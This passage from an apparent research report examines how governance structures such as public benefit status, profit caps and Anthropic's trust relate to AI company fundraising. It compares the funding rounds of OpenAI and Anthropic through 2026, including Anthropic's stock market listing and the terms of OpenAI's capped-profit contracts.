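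Etsy, the online marketplace, never became a PBC but did hold a B Corp certificate, a private label for companies that meet social standards. Keeping the certificate would have required it to become a PBC. Dorff and colleagues describe how it gave up the label in 2017, when the business was in trouble and after a campaign by activist shareholders. Etsy said it did so because conversion was complicated and untested for a listed company. In both cases the social commitment ended when the original business was in difficulty or coming to an end, much as the theory predicts for companies short of cash, but two cases can't show how often this happens.

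A company's legal status appears in a public register, but whether it still pursues its mission is much harder to measure. Chen and Mezzanotti found that public benefit corporations were more likely than other companies to file environmental patents, though no more likely to file patents in general. This suggests that the legal status may influence what companies do, but people with environmental ideas may simply prefer it. A test of mission drift would follow the same companies from before their first venture round to several years after it. Even then, the effects of different types of investor would be hard to separate. *The Hidden Cost of Venture Capital* (Aguirre, 2025) begins with Plum, a startup that raised money from both traditional and socially oriented venture firms.

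### Public investors and weak votes

A company with dual-class stock has at least two kinds of share, and usually sells the public the kind with fewer votes. In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) counted dual-class stock in 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025, and in 37 of that year's 90 listings overall. The average since 1980 is about one in ten. Lichtenberg notes that big investors have fought dual-class stock for years, but enough of them evidently buy it for these listings to go ahead.

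Ritter also calculated returns over the first three years after listing, measured from the close of the first day's trading. The last two columns give the difference, in percentage points, from the whole market and from companies of similar size and valuation:

| Listings, 1980–2024 | Number | Average return | Against the market | Against similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 | +18.6 |
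| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 | −2.4 |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 | −12.1 |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 | −13.8 |

The high returns don't establish that giving public shareholders weak votes is good for technology companies, or even that it has no downside. The shares would also have had high returns if buyers had insisted on a low price because they feared entrenched founders, and the founders then did no harm. Selection would produce high returns too, since a founder with a very promising company is in the best position to insist on keeping the votes.

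The groups also come from different periods. Nearly half of the dual-class technology listings date from 2015 or later, against about 7% of the single-class ones, and comparing each company with the market only partly corrects for this. Outside technology, the gap against similar companies is under two points. It is safer to conclude that weak voting rights have not prevented companies from going public, and that investors who bought the shares did not on average do worse because of them.

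Public investors may be less comfortable with control by trustees. Dual-class stock typically leaves control with founders who own many shares and gain when the price rises. The Class F share held by Anthropic's founders roughly fits this pattern, but the company's Trust does not, because its trustees have no financial stake and may be willing to make decisions that lower the share price.

### How far the results apply to AI companies

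The findings on PBC status apply most directly to AI companies, because those incorporated in Delaware are governed by the same statute as Lemonade and Allbirds. Conventional venture firms have backed hundreds of PBCs, so there is little reason to think the label alone deters them from investing in an AI company. No comparable sample exists of companies with capped profits or with trustees who elect a board.

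The difference in size is the largest obstacle to applying the rest of these findings to Anthropic. The biggest funding round in Dorff and colleagues' sample was $300 million. Anthropic's stock market listing raised about 270 times that, and about 32 times what all 295 companies in the sample received over the whole period. Dorff and colleagues cite an industry estimate that impact investors worldwide managed $502 billion in 2018. Anthropic's listing raised the equivalent of 16% of that, and most of the impact investors' money was presumably committed to other causes.

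A frontier AI company therefore can't fill its largest rounds with investors who accept a lower return to support a mission. A few generous pension funds or development banks would barely change the price of those rounds, but their money could matter much more in an early round of $100 million.

Demand for shares in the leading AI companies has been exceptional. The later-stage public benefit corporations that Dorff and colleagues studied raised about a quarter as much as their peers, but presumably few of them had investors competing to buy shares. Their average will probably overstate how much a safety restriction reduces funding for a company with more offers than it needs. It could become a better guide if demand for the AI company's shares fell while it still had computing bills to pay.

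## Funding records of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each took their first money from people who shared their concerns about AI, and later turned to venture firms, cloud companies and sovereign wealth funds. By November 2026 Anthropic was selling shares to the public, while OpenAI was struggling to finish a private round.

The tables below cover money paid to the companies, so they leave out employees' sales of their own shares. Most of the figures come from the companies' announcements, but those for Microsoft's payments after 2019, Anthropic's valuations in 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI's current round come from press reports. Valuations include the money raised in the round unless marked otherwise.

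**OpenAI**

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead or main investors | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2015 | $137 million | None (gifts) | Elon Musk and other donors | Individuals, philanthropists |
| 2019 | $50 million | $1 billion | Khosla Ventures | Venture firm |
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Not announced | Microsoft | Cloud company |
| 2021 | $2 billion | Not announced | Microsoft | Cloud company |
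| January 2023 | $10 billion | About $29 billion | Microsoft | Cloud company |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital | Venture firm |
| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank | Technology investor |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | Cloud and chip companies, technology investor |
| October 2026, still open | About $11 billion of $20 billion | $1.25 trillion before new money | Investors from the United Arab Emirates, Coatue | Gulf investors, investment firm |

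**Anthropic**

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead or main investors | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 (Series A) | $124 million | Not announced | Jaan Tallinn | Individuals |
| April 2022 (Series B) | $580 million | Not announced | Sam Bankman-Fried | Individuals, cryptocurrency companies |
| May 2023 (Series C) | $450 million | About $4 billion | Spark Capital | Venture firm |
| 2023–2024 | About $10 billion pledged | Mostly convertible notes | Amazon, Google | Cloud companies |
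| Early 2024 (Series D) | $750 million | About $18 billion | Menlo Ventures | Venture firm |
| March 2025 (Series E) | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed | Venture firm |
| September 2025 (Series F) | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed | Investment, mutual fund and venture firms |
| February 2026 (Series G) | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue | Sovereign fund, investment firm |
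| April 2026 | $10 billion | $350 billion | Google | Cloud company |
| May 2026 (Series H) | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | Investment and venture firms |
| November 2026 (listing and private sale) | $117.6 billion | About $1.5 trillion | Public investors, Google, Nvidia | Public markets, cloud and chip companies |

### From donors to the stock market

OpenAI's move from gifts to investment began with a dispute over control. *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026) recounts what the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla told Fortune. Khosla said that Elon Musk had pledged $1 billion but held it back because he wanted to be in charge, and that Sam Altman then looked for another funder. Khosla invested $50 million, twice as much as any first investment he had made in 40 years, and sent his fund's own investors a letter apologizing for how foolhardy the deal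 looked.

Khosla has traits of both types of investor in the theory, mission-minded and conventional. He invests for profit, but he also says he wanted to spread access to AI and did not want Chinese developers to dominate it.

The profit cap probably mattered little to Khosla in 2019. It limited first-round investors to 100 times their money, or $5 billion for him. By October 2025, OpenAI was worth 500 times as much as when he invested. His stake would then have been worth more than the cap allowed unless later rounds had diluted it by over four-fifths. So the cap could have become expensive for the earliest investors at about the time OpenAI removed it.

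Anthropic's first backers fit the theory better. Jaan Tallinn, who led the Series A, helped create Skype and has long funded research on risks to human survival. Other investors in that round included Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who gives away much of his fortune, and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive. Sam Bankman-Fried led the Series B, and about $500 million of its $580 million came from his cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its sister company. He was then a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long taken AI risk seriously.

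Anthropic's early funding is much closer to the predicted order, with mission-minded money first, than the record of ordinary PBCs. The next step fits less well. Spark Capital's 2023 round was smaller than Bankman-Fried's, whereas the prediction was that conventional investors would arrive when rounds outgrew the mission-minded backers. They arrived instead after FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 left the largest of those backers with no more money to give.

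The cloud companies then invested sums that few individuals could match. The rounds led by Tallinn and Bankman-Fried raised $704 million in total. Amazon and Google have since invested about 72 times as much, or about $51 billion including Google's purchase at the listing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

Anthropic's investors did not have to give up much for its mission. Amazon's notes from 2023 and 2024 convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the listing price of $83, those shares are worth roughly 40 or 16 times what Amazon paid. Nobody could have counted on such a gain in 2023, but Amazon also sold Anthropic computing power. A supplier can accept weak voting rights more easily than a pension fund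 can, because it also profits from its sales to the company.

By 2025 Anthropic's rounds were too large for venture firms to fill alone. Fidelity, which manages mutual funds, helped lead the Series F, and GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, helped lead the Series G. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Reuters identified the four leaders of the Series H. All four invest other people's money for a return. Anthropic confidentially filed a draft of its listing documents days after announcing that round (Anthropic, 2026).

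Anthropic has raised about $133 billion privately, according to a count by Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares, cited by the investment firm InterCapital. The two rounds led by individuals make up about 0.5% of that total. Tallinn and the other early backers may still have had a large effect, because they funded the company's creation and invested while its founders were settling its structure. But by the time the company went public, their money could no longer cover its costs.

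OpenAI went through a similar change more quickly. Microsoft first invested within months of Khosla and was the main source of new money for over three years, investing more than $13 billion in total. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, led the March 2025 round, and OpenAI had to meet conditions to receive the full amount. A year later, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of a $122 billion round.

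### Investors the companies turned away

FTX's bankruptcy gave Anthropic an unusual chance to influence who owned its shares. FTX's administrators put its stake, by then about 8% of Anthropic, up for sale to repay creditors. Anthropic received none of the proceeds, but its founders could object to a buyer. CNBC reported in March 2024 that the company had ruled out Saudi Arabia on national security grounds.

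The largest buyer was instead a company owned by Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of Abu Dhabi, which paid about $500 million. Other buyers included the trading firm Jane Street and funds run by Fidelity. The administrators sold the rest of the stake within a few months, bringing the total to about $1.3 billion.

Anthropic had also limited FTX's own power over the company. Amodei later said that Bankman-Fried had seemed to care about AI safety but had shown enough warning signs that Anthropic gave him shares without votes and kept him off the board. The precaution proved sensible, and the case shows a weakness in relying on investor selection. Bankman-Fried was by reputation among the most mission-minded investors a safety-focused company could have found, but a court later convicted him of fraud. If his shares had carried votes, those votes would have passed to administrators whose duty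 was to creditors.

In July 2025, Wired obtained a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He conceded that the decision would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't happy about it. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

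Amodei wanted a purely financial investment that gave the Gulf states no control, but he wrote in the memo that they might gain influence anyway. An investor who may contribute to the next round has some soft power over the company, he wrote, because the company could lose that money by refusing the investor's requests. He worried that the very largest investments might be hard to get without concessions. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without them, and refusing any that investors requested.

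This statement is close to the economists' account of staged funding, and it was made by the executive who would have to refuse an investor's request. It doesn't show that any Gulf investor has made such a request.

Soon afterwards, Anthropic took money from Gulf investors. The Qatar Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund, joined the Series F in September 2025. MGX, an AI investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, helped lead the Series G five months later.

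Excluding Saudi Arabia in 2024 cost Anthropic nothing, because FTX's creditors would have borne any loss from having fewer bidders. Refusing Gulf money in 2025 would have cost the company billions of dollars. This difference is some evidence that Anthropic gave up a principle once it became expensive. However, Anthropic had already let Abu Dhabi buy in 2024, when it had no financial reason to, so its objection may always have been narrower than critics of the memo assumed. The 2025 decision also changed only Anthropic's choice of investors, not a safety commitment.

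OpenAI has selected investors too, though its known reasons were more commercial. It refused Musk's demand for control, if Khosla's account is right. It also asked investors in its October 2024 round not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic, according to press reports at the time. MGX invested in that round, so OpenAI accepted money from Abu Dhabi's government about nine months before Amodei wrote his memo.

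The request for loyalty did not last, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Coatue and MGX have all invested in both companies. This overlap counts against the idea that a company's structure determines who invests in it. OpenAI dropped its profit cap and Anthropic has a trust, yet the largest investors backed both. Either they find the restrictions equally tolerable, or the restrictions matter little to them compared with the chance to own part of a leading AI company.

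### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic (2026) opened its public offering on November 10 with 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised at most $64.4 billion. Eight days later it sold more shares at a higher price. The bank syndicate then took up its option on another 147 million, and seven companies bought shares in a private sale at the same price. The final figures that Anthropic (2026) published on November 20 work out as follows:

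| Part of the sale | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Public offering, sold by Anthropic | 956.4 million | $79.4 billion |
| Public offering, sold by existing holders | 23.6 million | $2.0 billion |
| Banks' option, sold by Anthropic | 147.0 million | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale | 313.3 million | $26.0 billion |

The 980 million shares priced on November 18 were worth $81.3 billion, about 26% more than the maximum eight days earlier. Anthropic itself received $117.6 billion before fees from all parts of the sale, nearly nine-tenths of the total Forge Global counted for all its private rounds.

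Not all of this was new funding. Google paid $10 billion in the private sale, and AMD, a chip company, paid $2.5 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both payments came from financing the companies had already promised, so the amounts they may still provide fell by $12.5 billion. Nvidia bought $10 billion of shares and Broadcom about $1 billion, which leaves roughly $2.5 billion for Micron, Microsoft and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. All seven investors received non-voting shares.

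Public demand was high, though its best-known measure is unreliable. Orders reached about six times the shares on offer by November 12, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace* that orders were close to seven times the supply four days later, a faster pace than in SpaceX's own record listing. The final total was nearly $500 billion.

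But Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, cautions that such orders are nonbinding and padded. Investors who expect to receive only a fraction of what they request have reason to request too much. Even if only a quarter of the orders were genuine, they would have covered the 980 million shares one and a half times. The banks' full use of their option is firmer evidence of demand, because banks generally exercise such an option when the shares hold above the offering price. They had used this one in full by the day after trading began, when the shares closed at $88.91.

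The price looks less impressive against some earlier expectations. In early November, *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) still gave a possible value of up to $2 trillion. Anthropic's first price range implied about $1.4 trillion, and the Straits Times reports that companies sometimes set such ranges low so that demand can push the price up. Selling above the range therefore shows that investors were willing to pay more than Anthropic had first asked, but not what they would have paid for the same company without a trust.

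The public also bought only about 8% of the company. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of those outstanding, which implies a total of just over 13 billion, and the public offering was 1.127 billion shares. In the earlier illustration, the most reluctant investor the company needed set the price for everyone. A company selling 8% of itself to a market this large can do without many reluctant investors.

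Anthropic could still choose among buyers in the offering, and its bankers told investors that existing backers would have priority. But some investors were already passing parts of their allocations to others, and a company cannot choose who buys its shares once it is listed. Any Saudi fund can presumably now buy Anthropic stock through a broker, although it would get only a minority vote.

Many of the new owners will hold shares through index funds, without having chosen the company. ABC News' *Anthropic announces price of $83 per share for IPO* (2026) explained that Nasdaq changed its rules in May 2026 so that some very large listings can join its main index quickly. Many retirement accounts hold funds that track such indexes. These funds buy a company's shares because the index includes them. They cannot demand a discount for the trust, and the theory's sorting does not apply to them.

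### OpenAI's unfinished round

OpenAI sought funding in the same months. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* described early talks about a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more. By September the company was asking for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Some investors objected to the price, and OpenAI lowered it to $1.25 trillion in October, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates were to lead the round, and OpenAI was also negotiating with the country for computing capacity. The company wanted the deal signed by the end of October.

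According to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026), the investors wired $11 billion on November 6, and OpenAI hoped for up to $9 billion more. The round was still open on December 1, and OpenAI had cut its target to $20 billion and given investors more time to join, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

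This weak round does not seem to have caused the delay to OpenAI's own listing. In August, before OpenAI had set its $30 billion target, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would be a public company in 2027. Altman said in September that listing then would be "ill-advised". The later news narrowed the date to the first half of 2027.

*OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) summarizes several reasons investors gave the Financial Times for holding back. They complained that OpenAI's finances were opaque and that it was spending cash too fast. Its operating loss in a single quarter was $13.5 billion, more than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding. In September, OpenAI had also told investors that its annualized revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier.

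Anthropic's listing competed with OpenAI's round for some of the same money, and an investor in both companies called OpenAI the biggest loser from the listing. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one adviser to wealthy people said none of their clients wanted to join OpenAI's round, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. Shares across the AI industry were also falling, partly because investors feared stricter regulation after the midterm elections. But Anthropic sold its shares in the same market, so the decline can't explain the difference between the two companies.

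### Finances or governance

None of these reasons concerns the OpenAI Foundation's control of the company or its right to put the mission first. But investors might hesitate to criticize a safety mission to a reporter, or they might have considered the Foundation's powers before they looked at the accounts. So it helps to look at their investment decisions as well as their stated reasons.

OpenAI's own record is the most useful comparison. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 but had trouble raising $20 billion that autumn. The Foundation controlled the company both times, and OpenAI had removed the profit cap before the March round, so neither easily explains such a large change. By autumn, OpenAI's reported revenue had changed and the price was 47% higher than in March.

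The revenue figures make the price look particularly hard to defend:

- OpenAI's first request, $1.4 trillion, was about 20 times the annualized revenue of nearly $70 billion that it had reported in August.
- After it corrected the revenue figure to $50 billion, the same request came to 28 times revenue. The reduced valuation of $1.25 trillion was still 25 times.
- Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion with annualized revenue of $81 billion at the end of October, or just under 19 times.

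OpenAI had cut its price by about 11% after cutting its revenue figure by almost 30%. At Anthropic's revenue multiple, OpenAI would have been worth roughly $925 billion, still more than in March. This comparison is rough because the companies may calculate annualized revenue differently. But Anthropic was also growing far faster, with quarterly revenue up 1,127% in a year, while OpenAI's annualized revenue rose by 77%. An investor who cared only about money had good reason to prefer Anthropic at these prices.

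OpenAI had more than $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centers in July, and Zinner puts Anthropic's at roughly $900 billion. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that loss came from changes in the value of its convertible notes, which an operating loss would exclude, although ABC News took it as a sign of heavy spending.

Anthropic's record suggests that restrictions on investors do not frighten away capital. Its trustees elect four of the seven directors, and the founders can outvote the public on the other three. The Irish Times (2026), in *After Anthropic’s public debut*, noted that the company was still on course to become the most valuable public benefit corporation when it listed. Its valuation also grew faster than OpenAI's. Between March 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI gave up its profit cap, and its valuation rose from $300 billion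 to $852 billion, a factor of 2.8. Over almost the same period, Anthropic's rose from $61.5 billion to $380 billion, a factor of 6.2, with its trust in place throughout.

The figures also don't support the conclusion that investors like the trust, because Anthropic's sales would probably have pushed up its value under any structure. Investors may still apply a discount for the trust that nobody can see. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that the $965 billion valuation of the Series H depended on gross margins of 40% to 50% and on revenue of at least $345 billion in 2030. It estimated that with margins below 35%, a fair value would be 70% to 81% lower, or about $180 billion to $290 billion. With that much uncertainty, even a 20% discount for the trust would be impossible to detect from the price alone.

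The complaint about opaque accounts is arguably about governance in the ordinary sense, since it concerns what a company tells its owners. Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts to go public, while OpenAI, as a private company, did not. Better disclosure would probably help OpenAI's funding round more than weakening the Foundation would, and it would leave every restriction on investors in place.

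The theory nevertheless predicts that restrictions will loosen when a company wants more cash than willing investors have offered, as OpenAI does in December 2026. A backer who could supply most of the missing $9 billion would be hard to replace. Press accounts of the round mention a lower price, a smaller target, more time and the talks about computing capacity in the Emirates, but none mentions an investor asking to change the Foundation's powers.

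## Contract terms in OpenAI's funding rounds, 2019 to 2025

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI raised much of its money as *conditional funding*, which investors could reduce or reclaim if the company failed to restructure. Investors wanted the restructuring to replace terms that dated from 2019, when OpenAI first took investment.

### The cap and the order of payment

OpenAI put warnings in large purple boxes at the top of the paperwork its early investors signed. The for-profit arm's operating agreement, quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, advised people to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play once AI could outperform people at most work. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter from its lawyers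 to California's attorney general, the company also told investors that it might never make a profit and that it could reinvest all of its cash without owing them anything.

OpenAI negotiated the cap on each investor's returns separately and in advance. The first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could receive up to 100 times their investment. OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower caps as it made progress and the risk fell.

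The later caps were much lower. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a court filing by Elon Musk's lawyers that puts Microsoft's multiple at 20 for its 2019 investment and at 6 for those of 2021 and 2023. This matches a remark by Sam Altman in 2021, recorded in the online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, that the cap was "single digits now". Musk's lawyers were suing OpenAI, but it is possible to check their numbers:

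$1 billion × 20 + $2 billion × 6 + $10 billion × 6 = $92 billion.

Microsoft's maximum return on its early investments in OpenAI was $92 billion, according to documents that Fortune (2023) saw shortly before the last of those investments closed. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports the same figure from Microsoft's own planning documents.

The caps limited how much each investor could receive, and a separate payment order set who was paid first. In the documents Fortune saw, OpenAI's first profits would repay the original investment of its "first close partners", probably some of the earliest backers. Microsoft would then take 75% of profits until it had recovered its investment. According to the filing by Musk's lawyers, the nonprofit would get only 2% of profits until outside investors had collected their full returns, $261 billion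 in all. At that rate, the nonprofit would have received about $5 billion by then.

Everything after that belonged to the nonprofit, which also held a capped stake that OpenAI had given it in 2019 in exchange for assets. The nonprofit's claim was extremely hard to value. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported in 2024 that valuation experts could not say whether a restructured OpenAI would owe the nonprofit closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

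### The cap on a $50 million stake

Khosla Ventures paid $50 million when OpenAI was worth $1 billion, which would make its stake 5% of the company. Suppose that the stake stayed at 5% and that OpenAI divided its profits among all holders in proportion, ignoring the order of payment. The cap of 100 times would then have worked as follows:

| Total profit paid out (illustration) | 5% share before the cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives from this stake |
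|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| $300 billion | $15 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | $5 billion | $45 billion |

Later rounds would have diluted the stake. If it had fallen to 2% of the company, the cap would not have reduced the investor's payout until total payouts passed $250 billion. An investor who reached the cap after 20 years would still have earned 100 times the original investment, a return of about 26% a year.

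Even a much lower cap did not worry Microsoft. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in a July 2019 email, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits, that she was not sure the cap was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to make far more from selling computing than from its capped return. Her reaction fits the prediction that investors will ask for little in exchange for a restriction they don't expect to matter. It also shows that a company could accept the cap without caring about the mission.

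A cap of six times their investment would have mattered much more to investors in the October 2024 round. OpenAI has not published the cap they would otherwise have had, but suppose it was the same as Microsoft's last one. The October 2024 investors bought in at a valuation of $157 billion, and by October 2026 OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that price, after dilution in the two large rounds in between, their stake would have been worth roughly six times what they paid, so on paper they would have reached the cap in two years. Investors who expected such growth had good reason to want the cap removed.

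### Caps that rise every year

OpenAI reportedly loosened the cap before removing it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, and notes that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. The filing by Musk's lawyers describes the same increase, but only for Microsoft's 2023 investment, so it may not have applied to all investors.

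If the cap increase applied to the first investors, the $5 billion limit on a $50 million stake would have passed $10 billion after four years and reached about $31 billion after ten. Over the same ten years, a cap of six times the investment would have risen to 37 times.

A cap that rises by 20% a year may never take effect, because an investor whose claim on profits starts below the cap and grows no faster will never reach it. The nonprofit would get a share of that investor's profits only if OpenAI kept growing faster than 20% a year or paid out its profits early. The 2023 change therefore greatly weakened the cap for the investors it covered, though OpenAI could still describe itself as a capped-profit company.

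The filing doesn't show who proposed the change. The increase came with Microsoft's $10 billion investment, so Microsoft may well have pushed for it. But OpenAI may also have offered it to get the money, or to compensate Microsoft for waiting years to be paid.

### The October 2024 notes

In September 2024, OpenAI was negotiating a round that would end the cap. Hu and Cai reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI’s stunning $150 billion valuation hinges upending corporate structure, sources say* that the valuation depended on whether the company could remove the cap. If the restructuring failed, OpenAI and its investors would have to agree on a new, probably lower, valuation.

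The round closed in October, raising $6.6 billion in convertible notes. Hu's *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia* reports that the deal required OpenAI to become a for-profit company that the nonprofit's board no longer controlled, and to lift the limit on investors' returns. If OpenAI did not make both changes within two years, investors could reclaim their money or renegotiate the price.

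News reports described the penalty differently. The Peak, citing the New York Times, wrote that the funding would turn into debt. PYMNTS wrote that OpenAI would return the money (*Half of OpenAI's Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring*), and Transformer added that it would owe 9% interest. heise online described a choice between a refund and more shares (*OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co*).

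These accounts are compatible, because a convertible note is a debt until it converts. If OpenAI missed the deadline, each investor could ask for repayment or for better terms of conversion:

- **Repayment** of the whole $6.6 billion after two years, with 9% yearly interest, would have cost OpenAI about $7.8 billion. The company was expecting to lose more than $5 billion in 2024 alone.
- **A lower price** would have given investors more of the company. At $157 billion, their $6.6 billion bought 4.2%. If the two sides had settled on $110 billion, for example, it would have bought 6%, at the expense of the existing holders.

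The second option is useful evidence that investors apply a discount for restrictions, as the theory predicts. Valuations alone could not show this, but here the same investors expected to pay less if OpenAI kept the restrictions than if it removed them. The size of the discount is unknown because they left the lower price to be negotiated later. Part of the discount might also have reflected lost confidence in managers who had promised a restructuring and failed to deliver it.

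OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, a year before the deadline, but the nonprofit kept control. If Hu's account of the conditions is right, OpenAI met only one of them. The investors still received ordinary shares. The contract may have been looser on control than the reports suggested, or the investors may have decided that uncapped shares in a fast-growing company were worth having anyway. Either way, they did not care enough about the nonprofit's control to undo the deal.

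### The request not to fund rivals

In the same round, OpenAI in turn asked investors not to fund five rivals. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* lists them as Anthropic, Musk's xAI, Safe Superintelligence (started by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever), and the AI search firms Perplexity and Glean. The request did not apply to past investments, so SoftBank and Fidelity could keep their stakes in xAI.

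OpenAI's leaders had been considering asking investors not to back competitors since at least October 2022. Hoffman, one of OpenAI's first investors and a board member, had co-founded a competing lab called Inflection, and Sutskever wrote that he felt betrayed. In messages from that month, which Heath published, Altman wrote that OpenAI now had "the leverage to ask for a soft promise" from new investors not to back competitors. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, planned to ask one prospective investor for such a commitment.

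In 2019 OpenAI described its first investors, including Hoffman's foundation, as "mission-aligned". Three years later its leaders were worried about their investors' loyalty. The messages and the 2024 request are direct evidence that OpenAI selected investors, but they don't suggest that it did so to protect safety. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence also had safety missions, so the request would have excluded investors who wanted to support several safety-minded labs, perhaps because no single one could be trusted to succeed.

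### SoftBank's condition

OpenAI's next agreement was much larger and had a closer deadline. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives the main terms of the contract, signed on March 31, 2025. SoftBank committed up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money, and planned to pass $10 billion of that to co-investors. It would pay $10 billion in April. In December it would pay up to $30 billion more if OpenAI had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", and only $10 billion if not. The waterfall set the order in which OpenAI divided its profits, and the caps on them.

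SoftBank set a deadline of the end of 2025, or early 2026 in certain circumstances. Investors in the 2024 notes had given OpenAI until October 2026, so SoftBank's terms shortened the time available by most of a year.

News reports gave three different totals for the conditional part. PYMNTS put it at half of the $40 billion. CNBC, in a story carried by NBC Philadelphia, reported that SoftBank's part would shrink by $10 billion. Reuters (2025) later described the whole $30 billion December payment as contingent. SoftBank's rules on co-investors explain most of the difference:

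| Source of the money | If OpenAI restructured | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Co-investors | $10 billion | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $40 billion | $20 billion to $30 billion |

Money from co-investors would reduce SoftBank's payment only if OpenAI restructured. Otherwise, SoftBank would owe the full $10 billion in December even if co-investors contributed another $10 billion. SoftBank's own contribution would therefore fall by $10 billion, as CNBC reported. The whole round would also fall by $10 billion if the co-investors still took part, or by $20 billion, the figure in PYMNTS, if they did not. The $30 billion in Reuters overstates what OpenAI could lose, because SoftBank owed $10 billion of that payment in any case.

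Co-investors supplied $2.5 billion of the April payment, according to Fortune (2025), so SoftBank might have paid only $17.5 billion without a restructuring. The completed round totaled $41 billion instead of $40 billion because co-investors put in $11 billion, according to TechInformed.

Failure would have left OpenAI without $10 billion to $20 billion from the new round, and it might also have had to repay the $6.6 billion from 2024. Together, these sums are roughly four to seven times its reported 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion.

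In late October, SoftBank's board reportedly approved the last $22.5 billion of SoftBank's own investment, on the condition that OpenAI finish restructuring. OpenAI announced its new structure three days after that report. SoftBank paid on December 26, which brought its stake to about 11%, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

The published condition covers how OpenAI divided its profits and does not mention who controlled the company. In April 2025, however, OpenAI was arguing that it needed to remove the nonprofit's controlling role to raise money, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. In May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. SoftBank, its largest investor that year, then paid in full.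 Investors may well have preferred a company without a controlling nonprofit, but SoftBank did not require that change.

### The investors who declined

OpenAI made its most direct statement about investor selection in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on May 15, 2025. Its lawyers wrote that many potential investors in its recent rounds had "declined to invest" because of its structure, and that the investments it did secure depended on changing that structure soon. They were responding to a petition from a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that had asked Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

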